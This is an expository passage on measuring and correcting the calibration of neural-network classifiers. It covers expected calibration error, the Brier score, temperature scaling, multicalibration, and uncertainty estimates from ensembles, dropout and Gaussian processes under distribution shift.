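This definition covers only the answer the model chose. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes it from two stricter kinds of calibration. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probability to be right on its own, and canonical calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. A doctor needs one of the stricter kinds to also know how likely the second-ranked disease is. Most of the studies below use the simple definition. For yes-or-no questions, engineers usually check the probability of "yes", such as the chance that a patient has the disease.

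### Expected calibration error

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so engineers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers.

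| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 450 | 90% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.9 points.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If the engineers put all 1,000 answers in one bin, the average confidence is 83.5%, the accuracy is 79.6%, and the ECE falls to 3.9 points. The model is underconfident in the lowest band and overconfident in the others, so these errors partly cancel in a single bin.

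Too many bins cause the opposite problem by making ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence close to 80%, chance alone produces a gap of about 1 point when they share one bin. With 100 bins of ten answers each, the typical gap is about 10 points, and the gaps can't cancel because ECE ignores their direction.

These chance gaps are smaller for more accurate models, which can distort comparisons. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from one family and found that the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Larger test sets reduce the problem. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compared ECE with a smoothed version that doesn't use bins, and found that the two almost always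 agreed on datasets of more than 100,000 images or texts.

ECE's other fault is that a useless model can get a perfect score, which more data won't fix. In the first section's screening example, 50 of 1,000 people had the disease. A program that gives everyone a 5% chance of disease has an ECE of zero, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to examine. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender could do the same by assigning everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for that community, but the members who are likely to repay would lose out.

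### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins and don't give a perfect score to such a program. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_i$ be the model's probability of "yes" for case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

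Lower values are better for both the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score appeared earlier in the comparison of weather forecasts, and log loss is the penalty that most classifiers minimise in training.

Both reward honest probabilities. If the true chance of "yes" is $q$ and the model gives $p$, the Brier score for that case will on average be

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the average is lowest when $p = q$. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Average log loss is also lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

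Some reasonable-looking penalties favor exaggerated forecasts over accurate ones. If an event happens 70% of the time and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of only 0.30.

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still about 1, but the log loss is 9.2, so a few wrong labels in the test set can raise the average log loss substantially.

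*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) links inconsistent rankings of models to calibration measures that violate basic principles of decision-making. Its own measures, which satisfy those principles, ranked recalibrated networks in the same order as proper scoring rules, regardless of bin size.

### Calibration without discrimination

In statistics, discrimination is how well a model's probabilities separate cases with one outcome from cases with the other. It differs from calibration. The screening model in the first section sorted people into a high band (40 of 100 had the disease), a middle band (8 of 198) and a low band (2 of 702). The table compares three ways of assigning a probability of disease to each band.

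| Chance given to high, middle and low bands | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| 40%, 4%, 0.3% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.034 | 0.11 |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 21 points | 0.92 | 0.107 | 0.36 |

The first version is calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. The third ranks patients exactly as well as the second, but its probabilities are so exaggerated that its Brier score is worse than the first version's.

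Engineers can repair the third version by replacing its three probabilities with the observed rates, which turns it into the second. This wouldn't help the first version, because it contains no information about which patients are ill. A model's calibration is often easy to correct after training, but improving its discrimination usually takes a better model or better data.

### Temperature scaling

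The simplest common correction for a neural network is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number $T$, called the temperature.

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights unchanged.
2. Run it on labelled cases kept out of training, and save the class scores.
3. Find the value of $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on those cases.
4. For every new case, divide the class scores by $T$ before applying softmax.

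Suppose the scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a confidence of 94%. Dividing the scores by a fitted temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 74%. The network still chooses the first class, just as doubling the scores in the first section did not change its answer. A temperature below 1 raises confidence and corrects an underconfident network.

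The cases for step 3 must come from outside the training set, because a network that gets nearly every training example right would look underconfident on those examples. Guo and colleagues, who introduced the method in this form, note that the validation set can be used and that the fitting takes a fraction of a second.

Two older methods work on the same principle. Platt scaling multiplies a yes-or-no model's score by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression replaces each probability with the value of a step function that never decreases and is fitted to the observed outcomes, so it can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

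### Overconfident and underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues tested networks in 2017 and found that they were usually overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a small network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9 points, while a much more accurate network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters raised it from 16.5 to 25.5, because it fitted the quirks of the small validation set.

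"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper does not claim to prove what caused the overconfidence. But in one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse, because the network became more overconfident even as it chose the right class more often.

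In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in newer models. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, the ECE was lowest at about pass 60. Later passes raised accuracy only slightly but made the ECE much worse. They also saw this in a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, and in a language model they trained on multiple-choice science questions. Their remedy is to save the early model and penalise later versions for moving too far from its predictions.

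Other studies of newer designs do not support a general trend toward overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that vision transformers were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. For one older design, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 points whether the first stage of training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect the network's design matters more.

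Some newer networks are less confident than their accuracy warrants. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) found that many leading models, including vision transformers, tended to be underconfident, and that several calibration methods made this worse because they were designed to lower confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence on ImageNet in three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8 points. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt's ECE was 1.6 points and the older transformer's was 2.1.

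The results also depend on the type of image. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration on their own kind of data. A temperature that improves calibration on that data can still worsen it after a severe distribution shift.

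A small calibration advantage may also matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assumed users could reject low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty as long as users rejected no more than 70% of the answers.

### When people disagree about the label

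ECE and temperature scaling normally treat one label per case as the truth. If 60 of 100 people say a blurry photograph shows a cat and 40 say a dog, the dataset records only "cat". A model that gives "cat" 99% confidence then counts as right, although the photograph may not justify it.

Dogah (2026) measured the effect in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, using two datasets that record the spread of people's answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For each pair of sentences, ChaosNLI has 100 judgements of whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the spread of labels in half of the test data. On the other half, Dogah compared the model's probabilities with the spread of people's answers, using a Brier score summed over all classes.

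In all nine comparisons, the temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score than the one fitted to the spread of human answers. The gap was only 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences, with an average of 0.079. The temperature that matched the human answers was about 1.3 times as high as the one fitted to single labels for photographs, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences. Isotonic regression left similar gaps.

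Disagreement between people probably doesn't fully explain the result for the sentences. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous examples, while the first temperature came from ordinary validation data. On one of ChaosNLI's two parts, the second temperature also matched the majority labels much better, with an ECE of 4 to 5 points instead of 15 to 24. This suggests the first temperature suited easier examples, which is a distribution shift. The models were also right on only 50% to 53% of the examples in that part. The result for photographs has less of this problem, and it showed only a small effect.

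The spread of people's answers is not always the right target, either. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, a model should divide its confidence between them. But if half of a group of doctors misread an X-ray and a biopsy later shows the right answer, a model that confidently predicted the biopsy result is better than one that reproduced the doctors' disagreement.

### How calibration hides a subclass

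Calibration is also an average over cases. Suppose a model gives every answer 95% confidence. It is right on 97% of the routine cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and on 77% of the remaining tenth, which are the cases that matter. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 97\% + 0.1 \times 77\% = 95\%$$

The model's measured calibration is perfect, but on the cases that matter it is 95% confident and only 77% accurate. In 1,000 such cases, a doctor who trusted the model's confidence would expect 50 errors, but the model would make 230.

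A larger test would confirm the perfect score. Changing the bins would not affect it, because every answer has the same confidence. Temperature scaling would not change the model's confidence either, because any temperature that lowered it on the important cases would also lower it on the routine ones.

This kind of gap has affected patients. Hansen and colleagues cite Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of software that predicts which patients need extra care. The software's calibration differed by race, so using one cut-off for everyone could give some groups less access to care than others with the same needs.

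### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration, which demands calibration within many groups at once. If $f(x)$ is the model's probability for input $x$, then for every group $g$ on a chosen list and every probability $v$ that the model gives,

$$\big|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid x \in g,\ f(x) = v) - v\big| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest gap allowed and $Y = 1$ means that the event happened, or that the answer was right. The groups can overlap, so one patient may count as a woman, as someone over 65 and as someone whose X-ray came from a particular scanner.

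The list can't include every possible group, because the cases that a model gets wrong are also a group, and only a perfect model would be calibrated on them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that a simple rule can pick out from the input, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. This also excludes groups that somebody picks afterwards because they happened to do well or badly.

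The original algorithm corrects an existing model.

1. Round the model's probabilities to a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 10%.
2. On new labelled data, take the cases in each group that have the same probability, and compare that probability with how often the event happened.
3. If a gap is larger than $\alpha$, change the probability for those cases to match the observed rate, then round again.
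4. Repeat until no gap is larger than $\alpha$. A correction for women may disturb the calibration for people over 65, so the algorithm has to recheck every group.
5. Save the corrections as a list.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) explains that the rounding is necessary because the requirement refers to the model's own predictions. Without rounding, there might be only one case at each probability. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes the last step in practice, in which engineers take each new case and apply the saved corrections to it in sequence.

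In the example above, the algorithm would lower the confidence on the important cases from 95% to 77%. If $\alpha$ is less than 2 points, it would also raise the confidence on the routine cases to 97%. This assumes finer rounding than multiples of 10%. Correcting a gap of $d$ in a share $s$ of the cases lowers the Brier score on the correction data by $s\,d^2$, so the two changes together lower it by $0.1 \times 0.18^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0036$, from 0.0475 to 0.0439.

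The same formula shows why the algorithm stops. Apart from rounding, every correction lowers the Brier score by some minimum amount, and the score can't go below zero. The formula also shows that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate overall, at least when there is enough data for the corrections to hold on new cases.

### How much data multicalibration needs

Engineers need enough labelled cases for every combination of group and probability. Measuring an accuracy of about 77% to within 5 points takes roughly 270 cases. If a group makes up 0.5% of the data and the model's probabilities for that group are spread evenly over ten values, the engineers need about 540,000 labelled cases in total.

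*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent proof that, for a fixed list of groups, the number of cases needed grows as the inverse cube of the allowed error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data. The length of the list matters much less, because the number of cases that suffices grows only with the logarithm of that length.

The cases usually also have to be ones the network wasn't trained on. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that it has no calibration gaps there for the algorithm to correct. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data, this didn't help in most of their tests, and on one dataset about credit-card debt it raised the worst group's calibration error by 5 to 10 points for many models. But setting data aside leaves less for training. On a set of mortgage applications, the split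 that gave the best worst-group calibration lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

### When it improves on ordinary training

Ordinary training can already produce much of the same result. If a network is miscalibrated on a group it could recognise, correcting the miscalibration would lower its loss, so training should tend to correct it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument mathematically. Hansen and colleagues caution that such proofs assume an idealised form of training.

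One study ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups. On tabular data, such as income and credit records, multicalibration reduced simple neural networks' calibration error in the worst group little or not at all. The main exception was the mortgage data, where that error fell by 3 to 7 points. On a medical survey, the original algorithm lowered a small network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5% without improving the worst group's calibration.

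It was more useful on images and text, where it reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests. For a vision transformer on tissue images from several hospitals, the error fell from 7 points to 2. For a network that classified product reviews, the error fell from 9.4 points to 4.7, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

Isotonic regression, which doesn't use group information, also helped in four of the six tests. For a language model that detected abusive comments, it reduced the worst group's error from 6.0 points to 3.2, while the original multicalibration algorithm reduced it only to 4.3. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first, because multicalibration is slow and very sensitive to its settings. They tested only yes-or-no questions, and the data needed usually grows exponentially with the number of classes.

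*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a later algorithm from Meta that needs no list of groups. Engineers choose features, such as age and country. The algorithm then fits small decision trees that predict the model's remaining errors from those features and the model's current probability. It adds the trees' corrections and repeats until the log loss on validation data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

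On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a starting model by an average of 56%, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. The error measure depends on both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence for it, so a small gap can produce a large error in a dataset with millions of cases. The result doesn't contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding about neural networks, because the starting model was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

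Meta also tested MCGrad on 27 live models that already had Platt scaling, and it did significantly better on 24 of them. Better calibration is only part of that gain, because MCGrad's trees can change a model's ranking of cases, and so improve discrimination, while Platt scaling keeps the ranking the same. In a separate test of 120 Meta models, the ECE fell for 86% of them. It rose by at least 7.6% for the worst tenth, and Tax and colleagues attribute these increases mostly to mistakes engineers made in setting up the training and test data.

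Some definitions of multicalibration, including the one behind MCGrad, multiply each gap by the share of cases it affects. An 18-point gap in 1% of cases then counts as only 0.18 points. If the limit is the same for every group, a large gap in a small group can go unnoticed in this score too. Tax and colleagues partly allow for this by adjusting the limit to the group's size.

Neither algorithm can correct a gap between confidence and accuracy in a group that the available features do not identify. For example, before a radiologist labelled the chest drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays, an engineer could have calibrated the network by age, sex and scanner and still left its confidence too high for the untreated patients.

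## Estimating what a model does not know

Multicalibration corrects a model's confidence within groups that the available features identify, using labelled cases from each group. Uncertainty estimates are meant to help with other cases too, by identifying inputs that the training data did not prepare the model for. A low confidence score alone can't identify these inputs, because a model can have low confidence for two reasons.

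### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

A blurry photograph may fit a cat and a dog equally well, and more training photographs won't settle which it is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A model may also give cat and dog 50% each for a sharp photograph of a rare breed, because its training data had few pictures of that breed. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more pictures of the breed would reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label for that input, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of those probabilities.

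The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. A doctor with an ambiguous X-ray can order another test, while an engineer whose model was trained on too few cases of a disease can collect more examples of it.

One network gives the same 50% in both situations, but several networks trained for the same task may not. The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

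$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a 50/50 split between two answers. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from network $m$ of $M$, and $\bar{p}$ their average. As Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) explain in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, the total then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

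The epistemic part is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The table compares two pairs of networks.

| Cat/dog probabilities | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Both pairs have the same average, so a user who sees only the average can't tell them apart. The networks in the first pair both treat the photograph as ambiguous, while those in the second are each fairly confident in conflicting answers.

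For numerical predictions, variances replace entropies. If one network predicts 10 and another 14, each with a variance of 3, the aleatoric part is 3, the epistemic part is 4 (the variance of the two predictions), and the total is 7.

### Problems with the split

The formula's highest value may not correspond to the greatest ignorance. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. One person considers every bias equally likely, while another knows that the coin always lands the same way up but not which way. The first person seems to know less. Yet the formula gives the first person 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the second 1 bit, because it measures conflict between the possible biases.

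More data may not remove the epistemic part, either. One common definition equates epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement term, and another equates it with whatever disappears as training data grow. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification of uncertainty can always satisfy both. The proof constructs a case with one bit of disagreement that no amount of data from the deployment source would remove, although a single observation of another kind would. The epidemic forecast described earlier also needed a different kind of evidence.

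What counts as chance also depends on the information a model receives. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as noise.

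In practice, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that the measure that works best for a task may not be the one recommended on theoretical grounds. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that the two kinds have no universally accepted definition. They built 13 partly artificial datasets with known true uncertainty, so that others can check estimates against it.

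One reply to this criticism is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict the network's reducible errors and another to predict how ambiguous the labels are. This substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks. The method needs data that record ambiguity, such as several people's labels for each case, and most datasets lack such data. Without them, it is safer to treat the epistemic term as a measure of disagreement and to test separately whether disagreement identifies errors.

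### Ensembles and dropout

The most common way to obtain several networks is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017.

1. Train the same design $M$ times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different random order of training cases.
2. Run each new case through all $M$ networks.
3. Average their probabilities to get the answer and its confidence, and use the spread between them as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

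An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and about five times as much storage. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that engineers can train the members at the same time, which shortens training time but doesn't reduce total computation.

Averaging also helps accuracy. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the Brier score is summed over all classes, the average prediction beats the members' average score by exactly the variance among their predictions. In the 90/10 and 10/90 example, the network that is right scores 0.02 and the other scores 1.62, for an average of 0.82. The 50/50 average prediction scores 0.50, an improvement of 0.32, whichever animal is in the photograph.

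The members of an ensemble trained on one dataset differ only through the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that this randomness appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, with a smaller part coming from which cases happened to be in the training sample. The ensemble doesn't measure that smaller part.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble of separate networks. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off before using the network, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each case through the network many times with different units missing, and treat the runs as members of an ensemble. They train and store only one network, but with 30 runs per case, each prediction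 takes about 30 times as much computation.

Both methods flag an unfamiliar case only if the members, or the runs, happen to give different answers for it. Neither compares the case with the training data.

### Averaging over possible weights

Bayesian methods start from the fact that many settings of the weights fit the training data. Instead of choosing one, they average over all of them, giving more influence to settings that fit the data well and that seemed plausible beforehand. If $\theta$ is a setting of the weights and $D$ the training data,

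$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \mid x, \theta_t)$$

where each $\theta_t$ is a random draw from $p(\theta \mid D)$. Nobody can calculate that distribution exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

Variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve and trains its centre and width, which roughly doubles the number of values to train. A Laplace approximation starts with an ordinary trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights, wide in directions where changing the weights hardly raises the loss and narrow where it raises the loss quickly. Applying either method to the last layer alone takes much less computation, but the estimate then leaves out any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. Computing demands still limit the full versions, and Vieira and colleagues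 had to shrink their network before they could train a variational one.

### Distance from the training data

A Gaussian process predicts each new case from the training cases most similar to it. Engineers choose a function $k$ that measures similarity. With one noise-free training case $x_1$, and a scale on which every case has a similarity of 1 to itself, the variance that remains at a new case $x$ is

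$$1 - k(x, x_1)^2$$

The uncertainty is 0.19 if the similarity to the training data is 0.9, and 0.99 if the similarity is 0.1. With this kind of similarity measure, uncertainty therefore rises away from the training data by design. The exact method compares every pair of training cases, and the computation grows with the cube of their number, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much work. Practical versions reduce this work by summarising the data with a small set of reference points.

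Pixels are a poor basis for judging similarity, so engineers often replace a network's last layer with a Gaussian process that compares features instead. Simpler methods measure the distance from a new case's features to those of the nearest training cases, or to the average of each class relative to that class's usual spread. These methods need only one run of the network and a store of training features or class averages. If the network has filtered out whatever makes a new case unusual, all of these approaches fail to flag it, because its features resemble those of the training cases.

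*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compares four neural-network methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, with a Gaussian process and another classical method. The tests used artificial data with two features and known true probabilities. All six methods were well calibrated on data similar to the training data, but none of the four neural-network methods consistently gave higher uncertainty estimates farther away from it.

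A simple estimate shows why these are different properties. Suppose $S$ of the $N$ training cases in some region belong to the first class. We can estimate the chance that the next case does too as

$$\frac{S + c}{N + 2c}$$

where a larger $c$ pulls the estimate toward 50%. With one training case, of the first class, the estimate is 100% if $c = 0$ and 67% if $c = 1$. With 1,000 cases, the choice of $c$ hardly matters. Nearly all test cases come from regions with plenty of data, so a calibration score can't show whether a model is suitably cautious elsewhere.

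Vieira and colleagues tested models that predict traffic speeds on stretches of road without sensors. An ensemble of five networks had smaller errors than a baseline that gave the same forecast everywhere. But its log loss was worse, at 2.39 against 1.37, because its uncertainty was low almost everywhere, including far from any sensor. A Gaussian process scored 0.98, and its uncertainty rose with distance from the sensors. The task suited the Gaussian process, since traffic speed changes smoothly along a road and the data had no other informative features for a network to use.

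### Calibration under blur, noise and cloud

The first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained image networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 types of damage, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and slightly damaged images, but its ECE rose sharply as the damage got worse. Ensembles of ten networks had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE under strong damage, and five networks were enough for most of the gain.

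The variational method had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test of handwritten digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, once the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. When Ovadia and colleagues showed the digit networks letters instead, most methods still gave confident answers.

Newer and larger models have not solved the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on everyday photographs. The study left each encoder unchanged, trained a new last layer for each of four satellite-image classification tasks, and added artificial cloud to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and nearly all the models became overconfident.

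Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images per task did not reduce the average expected calibration error (ECE) under medium cloud. The error rose from 40.0 to 40.3 points for the satellite-trained encoders and from 24.1 to 25.1 points for the general-purpose encoders.

Ensembles helped somewhat, but not reliably. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.6 points under medium cloud but raised it by 2.7 points under the heaviest cloud. Its five members were last layers on one shared encoder, which is a weak form of ensemble because all five lose any feature that cloud erases.

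A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. On clear images, though, it was worse calibrated than the ordinary last layer, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 10.8 points compared with 3.6. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a similarity measure that fades with distance, but the results were unstable, so they switched to one that multiplies the two lists of features together and is not strictly distance-based.

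The encoders may explain some of the overconfidence. When images were damaged, the features of satellite-trained encoders kept more of their original arrangement than those of encoders trained on everyday photographs (0.82 against 0.61, where 1 means no change). The last layer therefore received features that still looked normal, although they had lost as much useful information as those of the photograph-trained encoders. This is only a correlation, and Panopticon, a satellite-trained encoder, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

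### Why clean data cannot correct for cloud

Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature, to a model's scores on clear images and the labels of those images. Suppose a satellite company does this in June. If July is clear, the model will be right 84% of the time, and if July is cloudy, perhaps 34%. The temperature depends only on the June images, so it will be the same in either case and can't be right for both. Lehmann and colleagues' models were already close to calibrated on clear images, so the temperature had little to correct.

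Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, calculates how a shift in the data affects confidence and accuracy in a simplified network that classifies linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Before the shift, answers with score $t$ have confidence and accuracy both equal to $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. After the shift, their confidence is still $\sigma(t)$, but their accuracy is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where $\kappa$ depends on what changed. If $\kappa = 0.5$, answers with a score of 2 have 88% confidence and 73% accuracy. Dividing every score by a temperature of $1/\kappa = 2$ would make confidence match accuracy exactly.

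Finding $\kappa$ is difficult, and Bahi shows that it amounts to finding the model's accuracy on the new data. Estimating accuracy without labels halved the calibration gap on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets. When Bahi used the true accuracy, one temperature restored calibration on all five. A small sample of labelled cloudy images may therefore help more than a more elaborate method fitted on clear ones.

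### Does disagreement reveal ignorance?

Ensembles should detect unfamiliar cases because the training data make their members agree only on familiar ones. As some evidence for this, the 50 copies of one ImageNet network described earlier disagreed far more often on the harder ObjectNet photographs than on ordinary images.

Abe and colleagues asked whether that disagreement adds anything to the uncertainty of a single network. They tested 13 ensembles on familiar and shifted images, and disagreement was higher on the shifted ones, as expected. But among images on which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. Disagreement had risen because each member was less confident on the shifted images, which a single network could also have shown. They also found that one larger network could match an ensemble's calibration and accuracy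 under shift. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of their networks without getting this benefit, but Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy on familiar images, which is a fairer test.

Disagreement among ensemble members can also be a poor way to choose cases for human review. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports simulations in which reviewing the cases with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than reviewing the same number of cases with the highest total entropy. An ambiguous case can produce an error even when every member agrees that it is ambiguous. The simulations rest on simple assumptions, such as bell-shaped noise, so the result may not hold for every ensemble.

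### When the members share a mistake

Real networks' errors are far from independent, which makes agreement between networks weaker evidence that their answer is right. If five networks each made errors on 10% of cases, independently of one another, all five would be wrong on only one case in 100,000, and their agreement would be excellent evidence.

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 networks on ImageNet, varying factors such as the random seed, the order of the images or the network's design. On average, the networks were right on 69% of the test images. If their errors were independent and all images were equally hard, all 13 would be wrong on about one image in four million. They were all wrong on 14.3%, or one in seven. Networks with different designs made errors almost as similar as networks with different seeds did. Wrong labels explained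 only a small part of the shared errors.

These networks may have given different wrong answers to the same image, in which case the ensemble would still show disagreement. Some of the images may also be hard. In 81% of trials, people shown a pair of images could tell which one the networks got wrong. The experiment shows that errors overlap, but not that a shortcut is the cause.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature that was informative for only half the cases, and several more complex features that each predicted the label perfectly. A network using only the simple feature can reach 75% accuracy by getting the informative half right and guessing on the rest. Every network relied on the simple feature alone, and all of them misclassified the same cases, so ensembles of three,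 five and ten networks also stayed at 75%.

In a second dataset, all the features were equally simple and reliable. Different networks learned different features, and ensembling raised accuracy from 75% to about 90% with five networks and about 95% with ten. Ensembling therefore helped when chance decided which feature each network learned, but had no effect when training led every network to the same one.

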